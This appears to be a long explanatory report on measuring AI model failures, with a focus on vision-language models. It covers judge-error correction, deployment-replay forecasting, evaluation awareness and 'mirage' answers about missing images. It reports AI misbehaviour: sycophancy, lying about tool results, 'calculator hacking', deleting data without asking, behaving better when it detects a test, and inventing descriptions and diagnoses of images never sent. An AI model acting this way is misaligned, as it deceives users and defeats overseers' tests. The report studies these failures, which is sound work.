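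Judges rely more on the pictures when the task is to compare pictures. In *VisionQ* (2026), they choose between the outputs of computer vision methods, such as several edited versions of a photo. With blank images, every judge scored between 26.9% and 33.0%, close to chance. But the judges hardly responded to the quality named in the question, so a request to compare the shapes of objects might get the same verdict as a request to compare something else. In one example, two of six judges chose the right output when they saw only the candidates and the full question, and all six did when they also saw the original input. In general, including that input helped the larger judges and hurt the smallest.

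### Correcting a judge's errors

Even an accurate judge can give a badly wrong failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose that 1% of answers about images are wrong. The judge flags 90% of the wrong answers (its *sensitivity*) and accepts 98% of the right ones (its *specificity*). The share of answers it flags is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.90% + 1.98% = 2.88%

Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are wrong. The judge flags 90 of these and misses ten, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 right answers, which adds 198 flags. The total of 288 flags is almost three times the true number of failures, and someone who reviews them all has to look at 198 users' pictures that had no failure.

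If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can recover the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above,

(0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 ÷ 0.88 = 1%

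The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. A developer who assumed 98.5% would estimate a failure rate of 1.6%, and one who assumed 97% would get a negative rate.

To estimate the two error rates, people label a *calibration sample* that the judge has also graded, and they need to see any images in it. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from this sample. If the sample contains 1,000 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the interval for the example runs from roughly 0% to 2%, however much traffic the judge has graded. With 10,000 right answers, it narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten right and ten wrong answers, then labeling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. When failures are rare, that is usually the right answers, because a small error in the specificity has a large effect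 on the estimated failure rate.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses human labels to correct the judge's figure more directly:

true rate ≈ judge's rate on all traffic + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose people find 50 failures in a random sample of 5,000 answers, and the judge flags 144 in the same sample. The human rate is 1.00% and the judge's is 2.88%, so the correction is −1.88 percentage points. If the judge also flags 2.88% of a million other answers, the corrected estimate is 1.00%. The correction from the small sample removes the judge's bias, so the large sample can be used to reduce random error.

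The two methods give different estimates when the failure rate changes after the labelling. If it doubles to 2%, the judge flags 3.76%. Subtracting the old 1.88 points gives 1.88%, while Rogan and Gladen's formula gives exactly 2%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason, although its estimates can have more random error.

Both methods can fail on unfamiliar images, because such images can change the judge's error rates as well as the model's. Suppose users start sending darker photos and the model still fails 1% of the time, but the judge's specificity drops to 96%. The judge now flags 4.86% of answers, and the formula gives a failure rate of 3.25%. Only new human labels on the darker photos would show that the model hasn't become worse.

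A similar error can arise when a developer compares two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration sample for several models without justification. If both models fail 1% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 98% on the old model's answers and 97% on the new model's longer ones, the judge flags 2.88% of the old model's answers and 3.87% of the new model's. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on the old model makes the new model appear to fail about twice as often. The paper recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and treating a large difference between the models' rates as a warning.

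### Alarms for changes in the pictures

Human labels take time, so a developer may want a quicker warning that users are sending different kinds of images from before. A vision encoder can turn each image into a vector, called an *embedding*, so that similar images have embeddings close together. The developer can then compare recent embeddings with a reference set from a period when the model was working well.

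Nearest-neighbour distance can be calculated separately for each new image x. It is written d_k(x) and is the distance from x to the k-th closest image in the reference set. The developer might set a threshold that only 5% of ordinary images exceed. If 900 of the next 10,000 images exceed it, rather than the expected 500 or so, the difference is far too large to be chance, and reviewers know which images to look at first. Ye and colleagues used a similar detector on summaries of tasks.

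A change in the mix can escape this test. If receipts rise from 10% of the traffic to 50%, each new receipt still has close neighbours among the old ones. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the two sets as a whole instead. It starts from a measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v, often

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number σ sets how quickly it falls. Then

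MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the sets come from the same distribution, old pictures resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. For a simple version of the receipts example, suppose that similarity is 1 between two receipts or two product photos and 0 between a receipt and a product photo. The old set has 10% receipts and the new one has 50%:

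- average k(old, old) = 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82
- average k(new, new) = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50
- average k(old, new) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.50

MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.32. To see whether a value could be due to chance, the developer can pool the old and new pictures, split them at random many times and recalculate MMD² for each split. With millions of images, even a trivial change will be statistically significant, so the developer also has to decide how large a change is worth investigating.

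An alarm shows that the inputs changed, but the answers may be no worse. A new school term may bring many worksheets that the model handles well. If users switch from blurred receipts to clear product photos, the alarm goes off even though accuracy improves.

Answers can also get worse without triggering an alarm, as when a city changes its recycling rules. If software starts shrinking photos more than before, small print could become unreadable, but an alarm that uses the original files would not detect the change. An alarm that uses the shrunken files might also miss it, because many encoders, including the original CLIP models, reduce every picture to a few hundred pixels on each side, which made the small print illegible to them even before the change.

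### Predicting accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled pictures. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly on labelled data, *average thresholded confidence* finds the confidence level that 90% of those answers exceed. If 70% of the model's answers to new questions exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 70%. The estimate is reliable only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

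Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, show that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its errors. They pasted text onto photos saying that a visible object was not there, then asked models whether it was. Models misled by the text still had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean images. Choosing between models by their confidence could produce an error rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the best available model's.

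Their own method predicts which model will do best on a new set of pictures without running any of the models on it. It concentrates on misleading cues, such as a kitchen that suggests a microwave where there is none:

predicted error = error on ordinary questions + Σ (reliance on a cue × share of new questions on which it misleads)

To measure how much a model relies on an object's surroundings, Mohammad and Younis took 100 labelled images, erased an object from each while leaving the things that usually accompany it, and asked the model whether the object was present. From the model's error on these questions, they subtracted its error on questions about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. A separate detector estimates how often the surroundings are misleading in new images. Because the detector makes mistakes, they correct its estimate with the same formula used to correct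 a judge's.

Suppose model A has 5% error on ordinary questions and a reliance of 40 points, while model B has 8% error and a reliance of 10 points. If the cue misleads on 5% of questions, the predicted errors are 7% for A and 8.5% for B. If it misleads on half, they are 25% and 13%. B has the lower predicted error when the cue misleads on more than 10% of questions. Misleading cues could be common for a building inspector who photographs walls where a fire extinguisher should be.

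Mohammad and Younis fixed their predictions in advance, then tested the method on new images from two datasets in which 80% of questions were misleading. The simple rule of choosing the model with the lowest error on ordinary questions gave a model with 30.4% error, while their method gave one with 18.8%. On a third dataset, COCO, the method brought no clear improvement, contrary to their prediction. Across 87 earlier test sets, the method and the simple rule picked different models 29 times, and the method's choice was better in 27 of those cases. But on ordinary test sets with all 30 candidate models, the method did worse than the simple rule. Its choices averaged 3.8 points worse than the best model, compared with 1.7 for the simple rule.

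"Without labels" is also only partly accurate here, since the detector needs 650 to 1,200 labelled pictures from the new setting. Using 650 labels to measure each model's error directly would work about as well on the first two datasets, and on COCO direct measurement did better with only 100. The method saves effort mainly when one calibrated detector can be reused for many different mixes of questions. It covers only yes/no questions about whether an object is present, not counting or reading, and its scores often overstate the actual error. It can therefore help choose a model for a building inspector, but it can't measure how often a chatbot already in use fails.

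### From a flagged answer to a fix

After a judge or an alarm flags a group of answers, people have to check which failures are real. Some pictures need an expert, such as a pharmacist for a pill or a botanist for a plant. Reviewers can't judge the answers to others, because the photo omits what they need to see. Reviewers may also see intimate or disturbing pictures, so a company has to limit who sees them and for how long.

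Keeping both the original picture and the exact version the model received helps locate the cause of a failure. If a receipt is legible in the original but not in the shrunken version, the software that resizes images needs changing. If it is legible in both, the fault is more likely in the model.

Developers' accounts show how failures can get past both tests and monitoring. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable, and withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings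 to the training rewards, which OpenAI thought had probably contributed to the problem.

Anthropic described a different kind of failure in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). Three faults in the systems that ran Claude had made some of its answers worse, though the model itself hadn't changed. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% during the worst hour. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests didn't reveal the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

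The 0.8% figure helps explain why benchmarks can miss such a fault. Even if every misdirected request had failed, overall accuracy would have dropped by less than a percentage point. That is smaller than the margin of error on a 1,000-question test, which is about 2.5 points for a model that scores 80%.

Neither account describes a failure specific to images. Flattery and stray Thai characters show in the text, so users could complain about them. A fault that made a model misread small print in an image might go unnoticed for longer, because the answers would be as fluent as before.

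OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. To catch faults with images, such tests would have to send full-size photo files through the same software that processes users' uploads. A test that used images already resized for the model would miss any fault in the resizing. With users' permission, a developer can also save confirmed failures and test the next model on them before its release.

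## Replaying past conversations to predict a new model's failures

A collection of saved failures can show whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI's collection, Challenging Prompts, contains real requests that earlier models handled badly. In its report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed answer to 5.7% of the challenging prompts about hate, but produced hateful content in 0.039% of its replies to users.

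OpenAI developed *Deployment Simulation* to estimate, before a release, how often a model will fail in ordinary use. The method replays a random sample of past conversations using the *candidate model*, the one OpenAI is considering for release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### How a replay works

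Call the current model Y and the candidate X. The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from Y's recent traffic. For each one, it keeps the *conversation prefix*, which is everything up to and including that message, and removes the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, in a set-up that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of failure that the developer wasn't tracking.
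4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the judge and counts the failures. The share of replies with failure c, written r_c(X → Y), is the forecast for r_c(X), the rate after release.
5. If the developer releases X, the same judge grades X's real traffic, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

Because the past conversations are sampled at random, each kind of request appears about as often as it did in real use, so nobody has to guess the mix of requests. The forecast will be wrong if that mix changes after the new model is released.

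Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking labeled the failures in both the replays and the real traffic, so the forecasts predict its labels, including its mistakes.

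### Predicting whether a failure becomes more common

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the replays predicted the direction of change. For nine kinds of disallowed content, they could compare the replays with Challenging Prompts over three releases, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

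The replays did better than Challenging Prompts, but by a smaller margin than the headline figures suggest. The whole difference in those figures comes from five cases, three of which concern extremism. Challenging Prompts found no extremism failures in any of the models, so it predicted no change, which counts as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the replays were right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. A developer also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, and across all 27 cases, the replays were right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

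The replays also covered failures for which OpenAI had no Challenging Prompts, such as misstating what a tool returned. Across all the tracked failures, the replays correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common in 84% of the cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

### Assuming that nothing changes

Predicting the rate itself is harder. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the outcomes, per 100,000 replies:

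| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases. Reusing the previous model's rate also works well, because many rates barely changed between models. For GPT-5.4, the published rates imply a median error of about 1.5-fold whether one simulates deployment or reuses the old rate.

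Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the replays would beat this simple assumption. The results didn't support it. The replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 failures, but their average score was slightly worse. For a forecast p and an observed rate q, the score is

loss = −[q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

and lower is better. Common failures count for more, because missing by a given factor costs about 100 times as much at 300 cases per 100,000 as at three. The average therefore depends on a few common failures. Without fabricated facts, the replays would have come out ahead. Without lying about tools, they would have been much further behind.

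The replays did better when rates changed a lot. Their error was smaller than that of the old rates for eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. The developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much, only which forecasts differ from the old rates. Eight forecasts differed by at least 1.5-fold, and only four of those were closer to the outcome than the old rate was.

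Comparing a new model's replay with the old model's replay is safer than comparing it with the old model's real traffic, because replays that undercount a failure for both models can still show which one fails more often. GPT-5.2 had a real harassment rate of 56.0, but its replay gave 37.6. The forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 looks like a large improvement over the real rate but almost no change from the GPT-5.2 replay. The second comparison is closer to what happened.

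Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, then improved the method and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, and both corrections made the replays compare less favorably. The replays still beat rate estimates based on Challenging Prompts for six of nine failures, but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because the corrections came late.

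### The largest miss

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2:

35.2 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 21

In a million replies, the developer would have expected 17 cases and found 352. The old rate of 11.0 per 100,000, or 110 per million, would have been a better guess, off by a factor of about three. The forecast also implied that the problem would become rarer, but it became three times as common.

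There are two possible reasons for such an error. Users may have sent GPT-5.4 different requests from those they sent GPT-5.2, or the replay may have differed from the real product. To separate them, Williams and colleagues ran another replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. The full error then splits into two factors:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

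In the first bracket, the model and the kind of traffic are the same, so a value other than 1 points to an unrealistic replay. In the second, only the source of the prefixes differs. If new requests double the real rate and an unrealistic replay doubles the forecast, the two effects cancel out and the forecast is right by chance.

If the replay had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error for any failure would have been about 2.5-fold. The replay's lack of realism must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking.

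Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software. Their replays generated answers through a different system from the one that serves users, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because a web search repeated weeks later can return different pages, and a file the model needs may have changed. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, so a small difference in the browser tool could have a large effect.

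The error from changes in users' requests may have been small because the models were so similar. GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by about three months and served much the same purpose. A model with a major new ability could attract requests that are missing from the old traffic. Failure rates also varied from week to week under a single model, often more than between successive models. Product changes during those weeks make this variation hard to interpret, but the researchers think using only the most recent conversations might reduce the error.

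### Replaying work with tools

A coding assistant may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses. The simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

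A judge tested how realistic the replays were by comparing a real and a replayed version of the same piece of work and picking the one it thought was real. At first it chose the replay only 11.6% of the time. With all the extra information, it chose the replay 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The 120,000 tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, so the result may not carry over to customers' work.

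OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, by replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The judge flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge mistook the replays for the real work in 42.6% of comparisons, so they were somewhat less convincing than before.

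### New and rare failures

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in this traffic. They established after the release that their audit would have found it beforehand. This is limited evidence that the audit would catch other failures, because it covers only one, which was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of failure. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects every kind of failure that appears ten or more times.

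A replay, like any random sample, can miss rarer failures entirely. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI puts the limit in its own experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages, and it still uses deliberately difficult tests for rare, severe failures.

### Whether the model can tell

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave better as a result. Conventional tests are easy to recognise because they often look like exam questions or require a file with a standard name. Replayed conversations come from real users, so they should contain fewer clues.

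Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real use or a test, and two automated monitors read the model's private reasoning:

| Sign of awareness | Real traffic | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
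| Reasoning considers how it will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The second row includes only conventional tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The copy's false alarms on real traffic came mostly from schoolwork and from users trying out what the model could do.

The rates are slightly lower for replays than for real traffic. One commenter in a web forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors make models suspicious and that the replays contained fewer of these errors.

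The result may not hold for newer models. In the replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Some of Astra's good behaviour could therefore be a response to being tested. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model showed evaluation awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That check can't exclude awareness that the model didn't express in its reasoning.

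### A version with public conversations

Outside researchers without access to OpenAI's private traffic can replay WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The predicted failure rates were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when using recent private traffic. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

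*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found errors of roughly threefold on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate. An outside group can't see a model's private reasoning, which the judge uses to assess most kinds of dishonesty, but hiding this reasoning raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

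Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for six failures connected with agent-like work, such as lying about tools or claiming to be working in the background, as for the other failures. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6-fold for a group of eight failures that includes all six. Since 95% of all the predictions were within a factor of about 11, a few extreme misses probably account for most of the difference. The weakness is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and few of the conversations resemble long tasks with tools.

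### Did the study include images?

Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with "file attachments" because their software couldn't process them. They don't define the term or mention images, so it isn't clear whether they excluded photos. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* includes images among the files that people attach to a conversation, which suggests that they did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* is less consistent. Users add photos through a menu item called "Add photos & files", but the page treats video attachments as separate from still-image inputs.

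Even if the study included some photos, it wouldn't measure how well the models read them, because none of the 20 failures is a visual mistake. The closest is fabricating facts, but a reply counts as fabrication only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. If a model misreads a dose of 100 mg as 10 mg and its reasoning gives no sign that the figure is wrong, the error doesn't count.

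### What replaying photos would take

The developer would need to have kept the pictures, preferably as the original files. If the current model receives photos shrunk to 1,568 pixels and the candidate accepts 2,576, a replay with the shrunken copies would hide the candidate's main advantage on small print. The replay would also have to use the product's own resizing software. Tools for cropping and enlarging should be easier to reproduce than a web search, because their output depends only on the stored picture.

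Consent limits which pictures are available for replay. OpenAI says it applies the same rules to images as to other content when using them to improve its models, so a replay for that purpose would miss users who have opted out. Other people who appear in a user's photo haven't been asked for consent.

The judge would have to see the picture. If it misread pictures the same way the candidate did, the forecast and the later check would agree but both be wrong, so people would have to label some of the pictures. They might not need to label many, because visual mistakes are much more common than the failures in OpenAI's study. If a model misreads 5% of photos, 2,000 correctly graded replies are enough to estimate that rate to within about one percentage point.

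Follow-up questions are also a problem because the old model wrote the earlier replies in the prefix. The candidate may accept a misreading it wouldn't have made, and the replay never shows the mistakes it would have made in those earlier replies. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they weren't measuring visual mistakes. The developer could report results separately for the first reply after each photo upload.

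A change in the mix of pictures could also matter more than changed requests did for GPT-5.4. In the receipts example from the first section, replaying the old traffic would predict an error rate of 8.5%. If a budgeting app raised receipts to half of all pictures, the real rate would be 22.5%, or 2.6 times the forecast, even with a perfect replay and a perfect judge. A model that reads receipts noticeably better might cause such a change by itself.

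No developer or research group seems to have published a study that replays users' image conversations to predict a new model's failure rates and then checks the predictions after release. The vision section of OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra covers disallowed requests that combine text and images, not mistakes in reading ordinary photos. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) describes one way to grade responses. Annotators marked statements that conflicted with a picture, with the help of captions and a list of the objects in it and their positions. But the conversations were generated for the test, not taken from users.

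The VisionArena collection could serve the same purpose for images that WildChat serves for text. Chou and colleagues have used it to predict how models rank on a leaderboard, but not how often they misread images. Only a company with access to its own users' photos could check a forecast of that error rate against real traffic.

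## Test scores that do not measure seeing

Developers and customers rely mostly on benchmark scores because they lack forecasts based on users' photos. A benchmark records whether an answer is right, not how the model reached it, so part of a high score may come from questions the model could have answered without the image.

### Right answers without a picture

A test question might show the chest X-ray of a 70-year-old who has smoked for 50 years and is coughing up blood. The options are a lung tumour, a swallowed coin, a broken rib and nothing unusual. The patient's history suggests the tumour, because smoking is commonly linked with lung cancer. The coin is a weak option because nothing in the question suggests it. Test writers also tend to choose X-rays that show a problem, so "nothing unusual" is probably wrong. The question and its answer may also have been in the model's training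 data, a problem called *contamination*. A model could pick the tumour for any of these reasons without examining the X-ray.

The image matters much more in some fields than in others. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions from ten fields without the images, and at least one model was right on 46.1% of them. Adding the images raised accuracy by 77 points in one field and by about one point in another.

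Training does little to discourage such shortcuts. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Ahmed and colleagues show that the best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, but only by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H measures uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If a question leaves two answers equally likely and the image shows which is correct, ignoring the image misses one bit of information. If the question already makes one answer 95% likely, ignoring the image misses at most 0.29 bits. Ordinary training data also lack questions with missing or mismatched images, so they don't train models to point out that an image is missing.

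### Answers about images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models with 200 questions about images that were not attached. The paper calls it a *mirage* when a model describes an absent image without expressing doubt. Every model tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's answers included a Texas licence plate number and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the same nonexistent microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

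Telling models to rely on the visual evidence, as benchmark prompts often do, raised the mirage rate to 90–100% for most models. The companies' own chat apps produced fewer mirages, but the rate rose again when the prompt stated there was one attachment. A user whose upload fails could therefore get a confident description of a photo the model never received.

Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed serious disease from medical images it had not been given. Asadi and colleagues asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing image, and heart attacks and melanomas were among the common answers. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to name a disease.

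The researchers then tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On individual benchmarks, they kept 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

To test how well a model could do from text alone, the researchers also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and no vision encoder on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading VLMs, as well as radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark contains exploitable patterns. The comparison with radiologists is little evidence of who reads X-rays better, because the radiologists hadn't practised on 100,000 questions written in the same way.

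Test designers often look for such patterns by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess, but this check may miss many of them. When Asadi and colleagues added this instruction, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. A simpler possibility is that the instruction, which also asked for a written reason, changed how the model approached the question.

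### The mirage score

The *mirage score* is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. If a model scores 70% with images and 52.5% without,

52.5 ÷ 70 = 0.75

On questions with four options, however, guessing at random gives 25%. Subtracting that from both figures leaves

(52.5 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) = 27.5 ÷ 45 = 0.61

The correction matters even more for yes/no questions, the only kind in the version of the radiology test VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used. A model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 0.63, or zero after the correction. The reported averages of 70% to 80% are not corrected for chance, so they overstate how much the models could work out from the text.

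They also hide differences between models. Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to calculate the mirage score for three models on three benchmarks, and the results range from 0.47 to 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the three, has the lowest score on each benchmark. On the microscopy test MicroVQA, it answered 68.8% of questions correctly with images and 32.1% without, so the images added more than the text alone supplied. This contradicts the paper's claim that the text alone supplied more than the images added for every model and benchmark.

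A low mirage score doesn't prove good vision either. A model that responds that the image is missing gets no marks for that question, which lowers its accuracy without images and therefore its mirage score.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a clean-up method called *B-Clean*. Each model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the rest, this time with images. An optional extra step also deletes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer, but they didn't use it here. The table shows accuracy before and after cleaning:

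| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on the first two benchmarks after these were cleaned. The two models were then only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so the new order could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout.

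Deleting three-quarters of a benchmark doesn't mean that three-quarters of it was flawed. Suppose that every question truly needed its image and three models guessed independently. With five options, the chance that at least one of them guessed right would be

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

With four options it would be 58%. Real models tend to make similar guesses, which lowers these figures, but luck probably still accounts for many of the deletions.

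The method also keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the image, so the remaining text often points towards a wrong answer. A model that combines the text with the image will do worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. That may partly explain why accuracy on MicroVQA fell to about the level of random guessing. OODBench has a similar problem because it selects pairs that other models scored low. B-Clean is also unfair to models that weren't used in the cleaning, because it still contains questions they can guess. Asadi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

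### Does the model ignore an image that it has?

A model that answers a question correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. For example, a model may answer "red" when asked the colour of a fire engine without a photo, but check the photo when given one. Asadi and colleagues accept this and don't claim that models never use images.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for mirage-like answers from two open models that had been given the image. They labelled a reply "mirage-like" if the model had given the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, it had replied that it couldn't see one. They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's internal vectors. To prevent the probes from predicting the label from the topic, they paired rewordings of the same question about the same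 image whose replies had received different labels.

The simplest probes were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the replies scored 45% to 67%. The models' internal vectors therefore contain some information about the label that the wording doesn't. Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the vectors with and without the image, scored 71% to 97%. Its task was easier because the labels depend on how similar the two replies are.

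Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other it forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. If they are right, rewriting the questions would fix only the first kind. Their results can't settle the objection. A model that carefully examines a normal X-ray and one that assumes it is normal may both write the reply they would have written without the image, and both replies would then be labeled "mirage-like".

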